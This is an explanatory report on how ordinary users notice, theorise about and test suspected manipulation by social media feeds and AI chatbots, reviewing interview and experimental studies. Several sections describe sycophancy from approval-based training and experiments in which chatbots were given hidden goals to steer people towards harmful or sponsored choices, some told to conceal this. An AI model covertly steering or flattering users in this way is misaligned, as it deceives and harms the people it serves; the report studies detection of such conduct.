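# How Ordinary Users Notice, Test and Talk About Suspected Algorithmic Manipulation

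## What are folk theories, everyday audits and algorithmic manipulation?

In algorithmic manipulation, software steers people, through hidden or deceptive means, towards beliefs or choices they might not otherwise adopt. Users of social media feeds, search engines and AI assistants sometimes suspect that this is happening to them. For example, a video creator thinks a platform is burying her posts, or a student notices that a chatbot praises every essay he shows it. Neither can inspect the code, the training data or the company's measurements, so they rely on what they see on their screens, what they remember and comparisons with other users' experiences.

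Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, call the explanation a user settles on a folk theory. They call the checking that users do during ordinary use an everyday audit. Judging either one takes some knowledge of how the systems work and of what besides manipulation can cause the same experience.

### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting what that user will watch, click or like. TikTok's For You feed, a stream of short videos, is a typical example. According to TikTok, the system first gathers a large pool of videos that have passed moderation. Machine learning models then estimate how likely the viewer is to like, share, skip or finish each video, or to watch it for a certain time. The system combines these estimates into one score per video and ranks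 the videos by score. It then replaces videos that are too similar to those near them, and it applies further rules at several stages.

Much of the behaviour from which the feed infers preferences is behaviour that viewers may not think of as stating one. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues note in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* that the feed uses implicit signals such as how long someone watches a video. TikTok (2023) gives finishing a longer video as an example of a strong signal, and a viewer and creator being in the same country as a weak one. The company also says that follower counts and past hits are not direct factors, so a large following does not guarantee that a creator's next video will be widely shown.

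X (2026), the platform formerly called Twitter, has published the scoring step of its own For You feed as a formula:

Score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The actions include likes, replies, reposts, video views and "dwell" (time spent on a post). Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. Changing the weights can change which post ranks higher. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. Post A has a 10 per cent chance of a like, 1 per cent of a reply and 0.1 per cent of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.10. Post B has a 4 per cent chance of a like, 3 per cent of a reply and the same chance of a report, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24. B ranks higher, although it is less likely to be liked. If engineers cut the weight of a reply from 10 to 1, A scores 0.01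 and B scores −0.03, so the order flips without anyone having judged either post.

Platforms adjust such weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Outsiders also learn little from reading the code. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says that earlier releases openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, but that a trained model now selects what users see. A preference inside a trained model does not appear as a line of code that an outsider could find.

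### How an assistant comes to behave as it does

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the later stages of training. Engineers first tune the model on examples of good answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, reward signals are used to score its answers, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The signals measure things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and they can include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the app.

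Human approval is an imperfect guide to quality. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that a model trained for approval has an incentive to win it by any available means, perhaps including an authoritative tone that leads a rater to accept a wrong answer. A model can also win approval through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

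Two further influences act after training. The first is the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the operator can place ahead of the conversation. A few lines of text, with no retraining, can give the model an aim that the user doesn't know about. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used system prompts to give a model covert goals in experimental conversations with volunteers. The second influence is memory, the information that some assistants keep about a user from earlier chats. Because of it, two people can type the same question and get different answers.

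Users can also see different behaviour because of an A/B test, in which a company gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a product and compares the results. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before it releases a new model, comparing ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A user in the test group may see behaviour that none of her friends can reproduce.

An AI system's behaviour is misaligned when it departs from what its developers intended or from what serves its users. A system can meet one standard but not the other, as when a feed holds people's attention exactly as its designers intended but leaves them worse off. Misaligned behaviour is not always manipulative, since an assistant that deletes the wrong file fails its user without influencing anyone's choices.

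### What counts as manipulation

Rational persuasion offers a person reasons and evidence to weigh. Coercion leaves the person's judgement intact but removes all but one of the acceptable options, so the person takes it. Manipulation interferes with the judgement itself. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as deliberately bypassing or degrading a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that experts disagree about where manipulation begins.

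In an influential account, the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes the main difficulty with this definition, which is that most people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that the hidden part may be the intention behind the influence.

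Software presents the opposite problem, because so much of it is hidden. Carroll and colleagues note that people may not know how a system decides, how its makers trained it, or even that it is operating. If any such ignorance were enough, almost every feed would count as manipulative. A remark by Alan Strudler, quoted in the encyclopedia, gives a narrower test: the influence works only because the person is unaware of how it comes about.

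Intent is the most contested criterion. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, report that philosophers almost always treat it as necessary for manipulation. They cite Marcia Baron's example of someone who apologises for manipulating a friend but adds that he did not mean to and had not realised he was doing it. Baron suggests that the apology sounds odd because manipulating is something people do on purpose. Intent also explains why people blame manipulators. Kate Manne, however, argues that manipulation can be unwitting. This matters for technology because, if manipulation requires intent and software has none, a feed can only be a tool of a human manipulator.

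Yet training can produce manipulative behaviour that nobody intended. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender that maximises engagement might do well by drawing viewers into a long video series, because people who have already watched for hours are reluctant to stop. One can say a system has "intent" if it plans around how its behaviour affects its objective, but there is no agreed way to measure this. A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent also has a problem, because it would count a system as a manipulator if it did something covert and harmful just once while trying out actions during training.

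*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines dark patterns in chatbots without requiring intent. In interface design, where the term originated, a dark pattern is a deliberate trick such as a hidden opt-out. The paper extends the term to manipulative or deceptive ways of talking, "whether intentional or emergent", because outsiders often cannot tell which they are looking at. For the same reason, this report's working definition of algorithmic manipulation is steering people by hidden or deceptive means towards beliefs or choices they might otherwise not adopt, whether or not anyone designed the system to do it. This definition covers both scheming and careless companies, so it would be a poor basis for assigning blame, but it suits the study of users, who can observe effects but not motives.

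Persuasion and personalisation can feel like manipulation but fall outside the definition. An assistant that argues openly for a vaccine and gives its evidence is persuading. A feed that fills with bread recipes because the user watches bread recipes is personalising, and it would work just as well if she knew how the recipes were chosen.

Moderation, the enforcement of a platform's content rules, is harder to place because some of it is invisible. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) describes how platforms limit the spread of posts without removing them. They can exclude a post from recommendations, rank it below others, or do either for some users only. Anyone with the link can still open the post. If the platform does not tell the user about the reduction, it is called a shadowban. Platforms sometimes deny shadowbanning, and Kelley Cotter uses the term "black box gaslighting" for a platform's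 use of its authority to make users doubt what they know. Quietly demoting one side of an argument may steer people's opinions, while quietly demoting spam does not.

Malfunction is a system's failure to do what its operators built it to do, and chance is variation that has no lasting cause and will not repeat. A fault that blanks every counter for a day doesn't push people in any particular direction. The line between malfunction and manipulation is not sharp, though, because a fault that buried one party's videos for months would steer viewers whatever caused it.

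### Folk theories and audits

French and Hancock define a folk theory as a person's "intuitive, causal explanation about a system" that guides how the person thinks and acts in relation to it (quoted in Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues, 2020, *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*). Folk theories can be true or false, and they affect behavior either way. A creator who believes that a platform penalizes links to other sites will stop posting links, whether or not she is right. Alvarado and colleagues prefer not to use the term "mental models", partly because checking whether a user's model is accurate requires a correct model to compare it with, and the public has none for YouTube.

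Everyday algorithm auditing is the practice in which users detect, question and come to understand a system's problematic behaviour through daily use. Shen, DeVos and colleagues coined the term in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021). An expert audit is a planned study in which researchers, journalists or officials feed a system chosen inputs and compare its outputs. They may read the source code, send thousands of automated queries, or set up fake accounts known as sock puppets. Some hire members of the public as testers, but these are still expert audits because the researchers decide what each person tests. Experts have control over the inputs, but ordinary users run into situations that no expert thought to include.

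### An 80 per cent fall in views

In an invented example, a creator posts a cooking video every evening and usually has about 10,000 views by morning. On Tuesday, while making a cheap soup, she criticises the government over food prices. On Wednesday the video has 2,000 views. The drop has at least five possible explanations, but she concludes that the platform is hiding the video because of her politics. Her conclusion is a folk theory because it names a cause, fits the timing and will shape what she posts next.

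| Explanation | What would have happened | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Demotion | The platform ranks her video lower or keeps it out of recommendations | The loss follows her account or her subject: similar videos without the politics keep their reach, and the few people who see hers watch as much of it as usual |
| Outage | Servers fail | Creators on every subject lose views in the same hours, uploads fail too, and traffic returns when the servers do |
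| Ranking change | The company alters its weights or retrains its model | Other accounts gain while hers loses, winners and losers divide by something like length or format, and the new pattern lasts |
| Weaker video | Viewers do not enjoy this one | People who see it leave sooner and like it less often, and her next video does as well as ever |
| Display error | The counter is wrong but the audience is normal | Comments and new followers arrive at the usual rate, and the missing views later reappear |

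Some explanations for an apparent drop in views are quick to check. If a video still has its usual 300 comments, the view counter is probably wrong. Engadget's *A TikTok US power outage caused a 'cascading systems failure'* (2026) reported that TikTok told American creators in January 2026 that a "0" beside their videos was a display error and that their data was safe. Checking other accounts helps to identify an outage. In the same episode, cooks and makeup artists could not post either, according to a journalist interviewed in a broadcast carried by WHYY. A ranking change takes longer to recognise because the creator has to find out who gained from it. Company announcements may give her a hint, such as the plan quoted by Social Media Today to retrain TikTok's algorithm on American users' data.

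Chance is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A video that gets 2,000 views is unremarkable if the creator's earlier videos ranged from 1,500 to 40,000, but it needs explaining if they stayed between 9,000 and 11,000 for a hundred evenings. Even then, Gillespie argues, a post has no "normal" reach to measure against, because tomorrow's audience depends partly on who happens to see the post today. A video can stall if its first viewers are indifferent. To the creator, one unlucky video may look identical to one the platform has demoted, and she can begin to distinguish them only over a run of videos.

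Proof of demotion would not by itself show that anyone had been manipulated. An automated filter may have mistaken the soup for something dangerous, which would be a moderation error. But if the system quietly holds back criticism of the government, viewers get a false picture of what other people think, and that fits the definition of manipulation. This is true whether an executive gave the order or the ranking model was responding to a wave of reports from people who disagreed with her.

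## How do people come to suspect an algorithm?

People who do not know that software filters their feed cannot suspect the filter. If a friend's posts stop appearing, they look for another explanation, such as that the friend has stopped posting. To suspect the system, they have to learn that it selects what they see, notice a result that seems wrong, and settle on a theory of why the system produced it. However, most of the theories that researchers have recorded are not accusations of manipulation.

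### Learning that a feed is filtered

For *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, who roughly matched the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and income. They asked each person to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something publicly, and to say whether the post would appear in their News Feed. Twenty-five of the 40 did not know that Facebook filtered the feed and expected to find Sarah's post there. When they missed a friend's post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or logged in too rarely.

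The researchers then showed participants a tool called FeedVis, which displayed everything their friends had recently posted beside the posts Facebook had put in their feed. Fifteen of the unaware participants were very surprised by how much was missing. Some had already attributed the missing posts to their friends rather than to the algorithm, and had drawn conclusions about those friendships. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted, and others thought that a friend had chosen not to share things with them.

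Nineteen participants, including some who already knew about the filter, were dissatisfied or angry when they saw the hidden posts. Yet 21 came to appreciate the filter during the session, because much of what it hid, such as birthday messages between other people, didn't interest them. When the researchers let them rearrange the results, they moved an average of 17 per cent of the stories between "shown" and "hidden", but 43 per cent of their friends to a different level of visibility. They seem to have objected more to the filter's choice of friends than to its choice of posts.

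These figures are now old, and later ones measure slightly different things. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, reported by the blog beSpacific, 53 per cent of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand why their feed included some posts and not others. This measures understanding, and a person can know that a feed is ranked without knowing how. In 2020, Alvarado and colleagues found that 18 YouTube viewers aged 37 to 60 in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany generally knew about the recommendation system but had a limited grasp of how it worked.

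Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*. Some deliberately steered the algorithm by quickly skipping posts they disliked or clicking on posts to get more like them. Because the study recruited active users, it cannot show how common such awareness is in the wider population.

Using a feed for years does not seem to be enough to make people notice that it is filtered. In the Facebook study, the aware and unaware groups did not differ noticeably in how long they had been members, how many friends they had or how much Facebook hid from them. But aware participants were more active on the site. They opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for the others, and all of them had posted and had tried to adjust their feeds. All seven participants who managed a Facebook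 page or group were aware, because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. With only 40 participants, the study cannot settle whether activity leads to awareness or the reverse.

### From a surprise to a theory

Comparison was the most common way users became aware of the filter. Twelve of the 15 aware Facebook users had noticed that they saw some friends far more than others, and a few had visited friends' pages and found posts that had never appeared in their feed. Seven had reasoned that something must be sorting the posts because there was so much material on the site. Only three had learned of the filter from other people or news articles.

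DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) looked at what happens after this point in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. In each interview, they wrote down every factor the person thought affected who saw a post, then asked the person to arrange the factors on cards. They then handed over more cards with factors from earlier research and watched whether the person changed the arrangement.

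Most participants (89 per cent) drew on evidence from the platform itself. Some of this evidence came from the feed. One participant's brother liked pictures of cats but kept getting wrestling videos, which the participant attributed to the brother having once liked a post featuring the wrestler John Cena. An exchange student from Singapore decided that Instagram ignored location, because friends in the United States were no more prominent in the feed than friends at home. Other evidence came from the interface, such as a button for hiding similar content, which led one participant to conclude that the content of posts must affect the ranking.

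Half of the participants combined such observations with information from outside, usually from friends or the press. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected the feed. She became confident only when her boyfriend, who had read about it on Reddit, told her that he had not seen one of her posts for that reason. What she took as independent confirmation was hearsay, though it matched what she had observed. (How groups of users build theories together is a later subject.)

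People also differed in how firmly they held their theories. The researchers judged 61 per cent of the theories malleable, because the people who held them admitted to guessing or readily changed them when given new cards. Another 29 per cent were rigid, and the people who held these tended to rely on their own observations of the platform, with little input from others. One of them rejected every new card. The researchers did not check any theory against the real system, so we can't tell from this study whether the firmly held theories were more accurate.

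A press report can lead users to form theories about an algorithm before they can observe it. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News wrongly reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one ranked by an algorithm. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *Algorithms ruin everything*, analysed all 102,827 original English-language tweets that used the hashtag over the next five days, coding about 10,000 by hand and training a classifier to sort the rest. About three quarters were negative, and fewer than one in a hundred were positive.

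The researchers attribute this anger to violated expectations. Users saw Twitter as a place to follow events as they happened, such as a football match or an earthquake, and the rumoured change threatened that. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a close friend's posts disappear from a user's feed. People who have no particular expectations of their feed have little reason to ask how it works.

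### What the theories say

Even among the angry users tweeting under #RIPTwitter, the theory that the company would choose posts to suit itself was fairly rare. Only about 22 per cent of the tweets contained any theory of the algorithm, and the classifier put roughly three quarters of those in groups that did not describe how it would work. Some users treated it as an outside force that would somehow spoil the timeline (39.5 per cent), some defined it simply as the opposite of chronological order (32.6 per cent), and a few expected a copy of another platform such as Facebook (1.8 per cent). The rest expected it to select posts by popularity (10.3 per cent), by what Twitter wanted people to see (8.8 per cent) or by relevance to the user (6.9 per cent).

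Surveys and interviews about existing feeds produced more detailed theories. In 2015 Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray asked Facebook users whether they thought the News Feed showed them every post their friends made. Alvarado and colleagues summarise the answers in six groups. Some people believed that nothing was filtered, and some that friends were restricting who could see their posts. A third group said that the feed would not show what they preferred unless they intervened, a fourth blamed it for posts they had missed, and a fifth inferred from patterns that something was selecting posts. The last group speculated directly about an algorithm.

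Eslami's team published the theories they had heard in a second paper, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), which lists ten. According to DeVito and colleagues, these theories include the beliefs that the feed follows a user's own engagement, that it tries to balance different kinds of friends or content, and that it is random. Some participants used a version of the display with visible hints about how the filtering worked. Springer and Whittaker (2018) note that such hints helped people come up with several theories and compare them.

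| Theory | What the user believes | Where researchers recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Everything friends post appears, and missed posts are the user's own fault | Rader and Gray; Eslami and colleagues |
| Friends' choice | Friends have excluded the user from their audience | Rader and Gray; Eslami and colleagues |
| Engagement or relevance | The feed follows what the user likes, clicks or watches | *First I "like" it, then I hide it*; DeVito and colleagues; Alvarado and colleagues |
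| Popularity | Widely liked posts and famous accounts come first | DeVito and colleagues |
| Balance | The feed mixes types of friends or content | *First I "like" it, then I hide it* |
| Randomness | Nothing systematic decides | *First I "like" it, then I hide it* |
| Company interest | The platform shows what suits the platform | DeVito and colleagues; Alvarado and colleagues |

Of these, the company-interest theory comes closest to a suspicion of manipulation, because it gives the system's owner a motive that users do not share. It appeared again when users protested against Instagram's introduction of a ranked feed. *#RIPINSTAGRAM*, a study of those protests, found complaints about commercial interests as well as lost autonomy, the power of algorithms and the promotion of mainstream content. An interview subject in the 2018 study similarly reasoned that Instagram must put celebrities'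 posts at the top because celebrities bring in money.

Most of these studies had small samples, so they show which theories exist but not how many people hold them. In a larger study, *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for the Facebook News Feed and Twitter from 3,375 people. They then asked further samples of about 1,500 people each to respond to the metaphors, and grouped the metaphors statistically into theories. This method can capture a general attitude to a platform even in people who could not explain how it ranks posts.

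A wrong theory can still be useful to the person who holds it. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* compares the ten Facebook theories to a 1986 study of home thermostats. Some people in the study thought the thermostat worked like a valve, so that a higher setting would give more heat, when in fact it switches the heating on and off to hold a temperature. They could still keep their houses warm. One of DeVito's interviewees believed that hashtags were the main driver of distribution on Instagram. After he added more of them, he got more attention from the people he wanted to reach, so he had no reason to doubt the theory, whether or not hashtags were the cause. Showing that a user's suspicion is accurate therefore takes evidence beyond its usefulness to that user.

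### Theories about identity

Some users believe that a feed treats people differently because of who they are. Karizat and colleagues (2021) studied TikTok users who thought that the For You feed suppressed certain social identities. According to Li and colleagues' account of this research, the users changed whom they followed and what they shared, both to make their own feeds match their identities and to get suppressed creators into other people's feeds. Since recommenders learn from engagement, these changes could alter what the system showed, which makes the original suspicion harder to check.

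Michael DeVito's 2022 study of transfeminine creators on TikTok describes five theories about how the platform's algorithm works. One is that it groups similar users and so helps communities form. Another is that it flattens identity, rewarding a few socially acceptable attributes while others meet with stigma. A creator can hold both theories at once, crediting the algorithm with finding her an audience that understands her while suspecting that it rewards her only when she hides part of who she is.

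A bad theory can do more harm to such users. DeVito (2021) describes how a person deciding what to show on a platform may be trying to avoid harassment or physical threats as well as embarrassment, and has to rely on a folk theory because the audience is so hard to predict. Each change to the platform may force her to revise it. It can be sensible for her to act on a suspicion she considers only fairly likely, because wrongly trusting the system could put her in danger, while posting less means losing some attention.

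### When an explanation lowers trust

If people suspect a system because they don't know how it works, explaining it might reduce their suspicion. Springer and Whittaker tested this idea in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*. Their system, the E-meter, read a short piece of writing about an emotional experience and moved a gauge to show how positive or negative the writing was. It added up the emotional associations of individual words, and on a scale of 0 to 100 it was wrong by about 16 points on average.

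In the main experiment, 41 people recruited online each wrote at least 100 words using one of two randomly assigned versions of the system. One version showed only the gauge. The other also coloured each word by the score the system gave it, which revealed nearly everything about how the system worked. Afterwards, participants rated how positive their writing was, how positive the system had judged it to be, and how accurate they found the system. The gap between the first two ratings measured how far the system had violated the participant's expectations.

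The researchers fitted this equation to the results:

Perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74V − 1.41W + 1.06VW

V is the gap between a person's own rating and the system's, and W is 1 for people who saw the explanation (the coloured words) and 0 for the rest. The effect of the explanation is therefore −1.41 + 1.06V. It lowered perceived accuracy by about 1.4 points for someone whose rating matched the system's (V = 0) and raised it by about 0.7 for someone two points away. At a gap of roughly 1.3 points, it had no net effect.

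Participants' comments suggest why. People who thought the gauge was right had no complaint until the colours revealed mistakes in the details. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw the system count "thrilled" as very positive. For people who thought the gauge was wrong, the colours gave an understandable reason for the error. Without the colours, some had guessed that the system was measuring their typing speed. In an earlier study of 12 people, one participant worked out a theory from the gauge, then lost confidence in that theory on seeing the word scores. The paper's title comes from that participant.

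The result is more encouraging for transparency as a remedy than the title suggests. The explanation reassured the people who already felt that something was wrong, as suspicious users do. Satisfied users lost confidence, which was partly justified because the system did misread words. In a companion paper, *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) recommend giving a simple explanation first and the detail later. That may avoid confusing people, but it also hides errors for longer, which suits a company more than a user who is trying to decide whether to trust the system.

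The experiment has limits as a guide to feeds. It was small, nothing important depended on the outcome, and it measured mainly perceived accuracy. Participants could also judge the system against how they knew they felt, whereas feed users seldom know what an unfiltered or neutral feed would have contained. FeedVis supplied part of that comparison, and reactions were again divided. Of the 30 participants who answered a follow-up message two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with the News Feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One had left Facebook, saying she felt lied to.

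Greater trust after an explanation is also weak evidence that the explanation was good. Springer and Whittaker cite experiments in which people rated random output as moderately accurate and were happier with a news feed after getting controls that did nothing. A company could therefore reduce suspicion without changing its system or telling users anything true about it.

### Theories of chatbots

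Users tend to attribute the motive behind a feed to the company or other users, but they can attribute a chatbot's motive to the software itself because it holds a conversation with them. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes two opposite folk theories, one that the system is a nascent mind with beliefs and wishes and the other that it is "just autocomplete". Lin argues that each mistakes a real feature of the technology for the whole. The model does generate text by predicting it piece by piece, but training and added tools allow the finished product to do much more than finish sentences, and fluent conversation is not evidence of desires.

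Some users also think of feed algorithms as human-like. Alvarado and colleagues cite research on Spotify users, some of whom saw the recommender as a social being that watched them, while others saw it as a machine that they trained. They also cite YouTube creators who described the algorithm as an agent who finds them work, a gatekeeper to be bribed or a drug dealer keeping viewers hooked. Conversation probably strengthens this tendency. Lin cites nationally representative studies in which people increasingly saw AI as human-like, and experiments in which human-like cues in an interface changed how people judged accuracy and risk.

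What users suspect depends partly on what they think the assistant is. If it praises a weak essay, someone who sees it as a mind may think it is being kind or trying to please, while someone who sees it as autocomplete may dismiss the praise as meaningless. Neither view naturally leads them to consider that training rewarded praise because earlier users liked it. The later stages of training alter the same internal values that hold the model's knowledge, although companies can also add separate filters. Lin describes the misconception that these stages instead add a removable safety filter to a neutral core. A user who believes this may imagine an honest assistant behind the official one.

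People who confuse AI models with search engines develop different suspicions. Lin cites a 2025 study in which users confused generating an answer with looking one up. Someone who thinks every answer comes from a stored document may take a false answer as proof of a bad source, or a missing fact as proof that someone removed it. But the model may have generated the false answer from patterns in its training data. The confusion is understandable, because many assistants now search the web for some questions but not others.

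Beliefs about memory run to extremes too, with some people convinced that a chatbot remembers everything about them and others that it remembers nothing. Lin separates three places where information can sit:

- the model's weights, the internal values that training sets and that ordinary chats do not change
- the context, which is the text the model can draw on while it writes an answer
- external storage, such as saved notes about the user or logs that the company keeps and may use in later training

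A user whose assistant mentions her divorce in a new conversation may suspect it of spying on her, though the information probably came from a saved note from an earlier chat. A user who assumes the assistant remembers nothing could instead mistake an answer shaped by her past remarks for a neutral one. Lin's article is a conceptual analysis with no new data, so it doesn't show how common these beliefs are.

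Interviews show people changing their theories about a system. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university between May and September 2025, 35 of whom used chatbots. The researchers describe a repeating cycle in which a failure, such as an invented fact, alerts the user to a risk. The user takes a precaution, such as checking the output, and finds a reason to keep using the tool, often that colleagues who use it would otherwise get ahead. Each new failure changes the user's understanding of the system.

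The students switched between treating the chatbot as a tool and as something like a person, depending on the risk involved. Viana and colleagues connect this with earlier research showing that people forgive a machine's errors more readily when they see it as a social actor capable of mistakes. Thinking of a chatbot as having a mind can therefore reduce suspicion as well as cause it. The cycle also depends on failures that the user can see. Users can discover an invented reference by looking it up, but they may never think to check advice that flatters them or subtly favors one side.

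## How much manipulation do people miss?

Complaints cannot show how much manipulation users miss, because people complain only about what they notice. Researchers therefore give a chatbot a hidden aim and measure how many participants detect the manipulation. In three such studies, the share who did ranged from under 10 per cent to over 80 per cent. Much of that spread seems to come from how the researchers measured detection. One team waited for participants to raise the subject, another asked about it afterwards, and the third asked while showing an unmanipulated answer for comparison.

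### When nobody asks

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised experiment with 233 people. Each person worked through three invented situations. Some got money decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others got emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. In the shopping tasks, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product that probably did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. Participants rated the options out of ten, talked with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

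All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had the participant's personality scores. The neutral agent had instructions to serve the user. The first manipulative agent had a secret target, one of the harmful options. According to its instructions, it would earn 100 points for winning the user over to that option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The second manipulative agent had the same target plus a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

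In the money tasks, people switched to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative agent. With the neutral agent, the rate was 28.3 per cent according to the paper's results, or 35.8 per cent according to its abstract. In the emotional tasks, the rates were 42.3 and 41.5 per cent with the manipulative agents and 12.8 per cent with the neutral one. Because some people switched even when the agent had no hidden agenda, the effect of the manipulation is the difference between the groups, which is between 24 and 33 percentage points for money and about 29 for emotional problems.

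Afterwards, participants wrote whether the agent had helped and what they thought of it overall. The researchers did not ask about hidden motives but counted the participants who mentioned them.

| Agent | Mentioned a hidden motive, money tasks | Mentioned a hidden motive, emotional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 2.5% |
| Manipulative | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Manipulative, with listed tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% |

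The differences in the emotional tasks are small enough to be due to chance. In the money tasks, the listed tactics seem to have made the agent easier to catch without making it more effective. But each group had only about 39 people, so the gap between 13.2 and 28.9 per cent is roughly six people. If the gap holds up in larger samples, the agent given only a goal would be more worrying than the one also given a list of tactics, because it did as much harm and attracted less suspicion.

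Between 75.6 and 86.8 per cent of participants also called the manipulative agents helpful, which Sabour and colleagues take as a sign that people were largely unaware of the manipulation. That inference is shaky, since a shopper can find a salesman helpful and still know that he earns a commission. Participants may also have noticed a nudge towards one fitness tracker but not thought it worth typing out, so the unprompted figures are best read as a minimum for how many people noticed. Of the three studies' figures, they are also the closest to what a company would learn if it waited for users to write in.

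### When researchers ask afterwards

Asking people directly should identify those who noticed something but didn't mention it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) put a direct question to 2,012 regular US e-book readers. Each reader picked a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, expecting to receive it. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would pick one about 20 per cent of the time.

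The researchers assigned readers to one of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page that listed the sponsored books first. The other four used a chatbot running on one of five leading models of early 2026, and the choice of model made no significant difference. In the mildest chatbot version, sponsored books came first but the chatbot described every book neutrally. In another, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The last two versions kept that instruction, but one also gave shoppers an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels, while the other told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

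After choosing, shoppers said whether they had perceived any bias or steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. The researchers combined the two answers into one score, counting anyone who reported no bias as zero:

Detection score = share of people who reported bias × average share of the books they named that really were sponsored

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
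|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People mostly failed because they didn't notice any bias. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3 per cent of people reported bias, and 80.1 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying these gives the score of 17.9. When the chatbot hid its aim, 14.6 per cent reported bias, and 68 per cent of the books they named were sponsored.

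The search page's score of 2.9, divided by the 24.4 per cent of named books that were sponsored, implies that about 12 per cent of its users reported bias, and the books they named were little better than guesses. So perhaps one shopper in ten will answer yes to a question about bias on very little evidence, and concealed persuasion raised that share only slightly. The shoppers who reported concealed persuasion did have better evidence, since they mostly named the right books. But every version of the shop contained some promotion, so the experiment cannot measure how often people report manipulation where none took place.

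The figures give a minimum estimate of how many people the chatbot influenced without their reporting it. With the persuading chatbot, 61.2% of shoppers chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% with the search page, so the chatbot moved at least 39 shoppers in 100. About 22 in 100 reported bias. Even if all 22 were among those it had moved, some 17 in 100 changed their choice and reported nothing. The true number is probably higher, because some of those who noticed the bias will have resisted it.

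Transcripts of the conversations suggest why the steering was so hard to see. The persuading chatbot almost always used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books, and its descriptions of them were 67 words longer on average than those of other books. It gave the other books warnings, caveats or a flat sentence or two. It rarely made things up. Criticizing the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored books did, but the researchers did not vary the tactics separately, so they cannot say that the criticism caused those choices. To notice this kind of steering, a shopper has to wonder why the chatbot was lukewarm about a book she had no particular reason to ask about.

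Dissatisfaction didn't reveal the manipulation either. Shoppers could trade their book for a dollar, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no reliable difference between versions. After the researchers explained the experiment and offered the trade again, the share keeping their book fell by about five points in each of the three persuasion groups, compared with an insignificant 1.2 points for the search page. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it after the explanation.

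Shoppers who saw the labelled version had read a warning and could see the word "Sponsored" beside the promoted books, yet their detection score was only 35.1 per cent, and they chose sponsored books nearly as often as people without labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the label but did not connect it with how the chatbot argued. Some may also have noticed the promotion but not called it "bias", since the shop had announced it. The low score is therefore weak evidence that two thirds of them missed the labels. The sales figures do suggest, however, that labels alone gave little protection.

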